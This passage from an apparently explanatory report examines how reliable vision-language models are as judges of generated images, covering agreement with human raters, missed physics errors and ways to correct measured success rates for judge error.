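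| From Nano Banana Pro | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| From FLUX.2-dev | 0.58 | 0.75 |

As a judge, Gemini was least reliable on explicit prompts, which are the more informative of the two counterfactual levels for detecting an override. Its agreement with people also depended strongly on which model had made the picture, so a difference between two generators' scores may partly reflect the judge. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient, so counts of the correct altered pictures it rejected and the ordinary ones it accepted would be more useful.

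Judges also miss violations of ordinary physics. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in generated images, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, and tested four leading vision-language models as judges. When simply asked to score one image at a time, the judges gave 46% to 55% of the flawed images the same score as the originals. Physically implausible details were among the hardest errors to detect.

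Even the changed scores were not all real detections. The judges changed the score in 32% to 45% of cases where the edit was harmless and should not have affected it. They did so only somewhat more often for real errors, in 45% to 54% of cases.

The judges did better when they compared two images along set criteria, failing to prefer the original over the flawed version in only 18% to 26% of cases. But they rarely treated the two images as equal when the edit was harmless, so they may sometimes have reacted to signs of editing. More reasoning did not consistently help with either method.

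It is safer to hide the request from the AI judge, ask it only what is visible, and have a program compare its answer with the rule, as Cazzaniga did with clock hands. This keeps the request from influencing the judge's answer, but the judge may still report the most familiar arrangement instead of the one shown. A second AI judge with the same default would give the same wrong answer.

Removing the background may help. In tests by Vo and colleagues, it raised counting accuracy by 21 percentage points. Measuring positions directly from pixels avoids the need for a judge, but it can also produce errors. When Khanbayov and Kurban repeated their measurements with a second tracking program, the results mostly matched, but for one seed the two programs gave different directions for the acceleration.

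Researchers who use a judge model should first test it on pictures whose outcomes people have already checked, including correct altered scenes and ordinary ones. If the judge recognises only half of the correct altered pictures and never accepts a wrong one, a measured success rate of 40% means a true rate of 80% (40% divided by 0.5). This correction works only if the checked pictures resemble the ones in the benchmark, so they should come from the same generators and cover the same rules.
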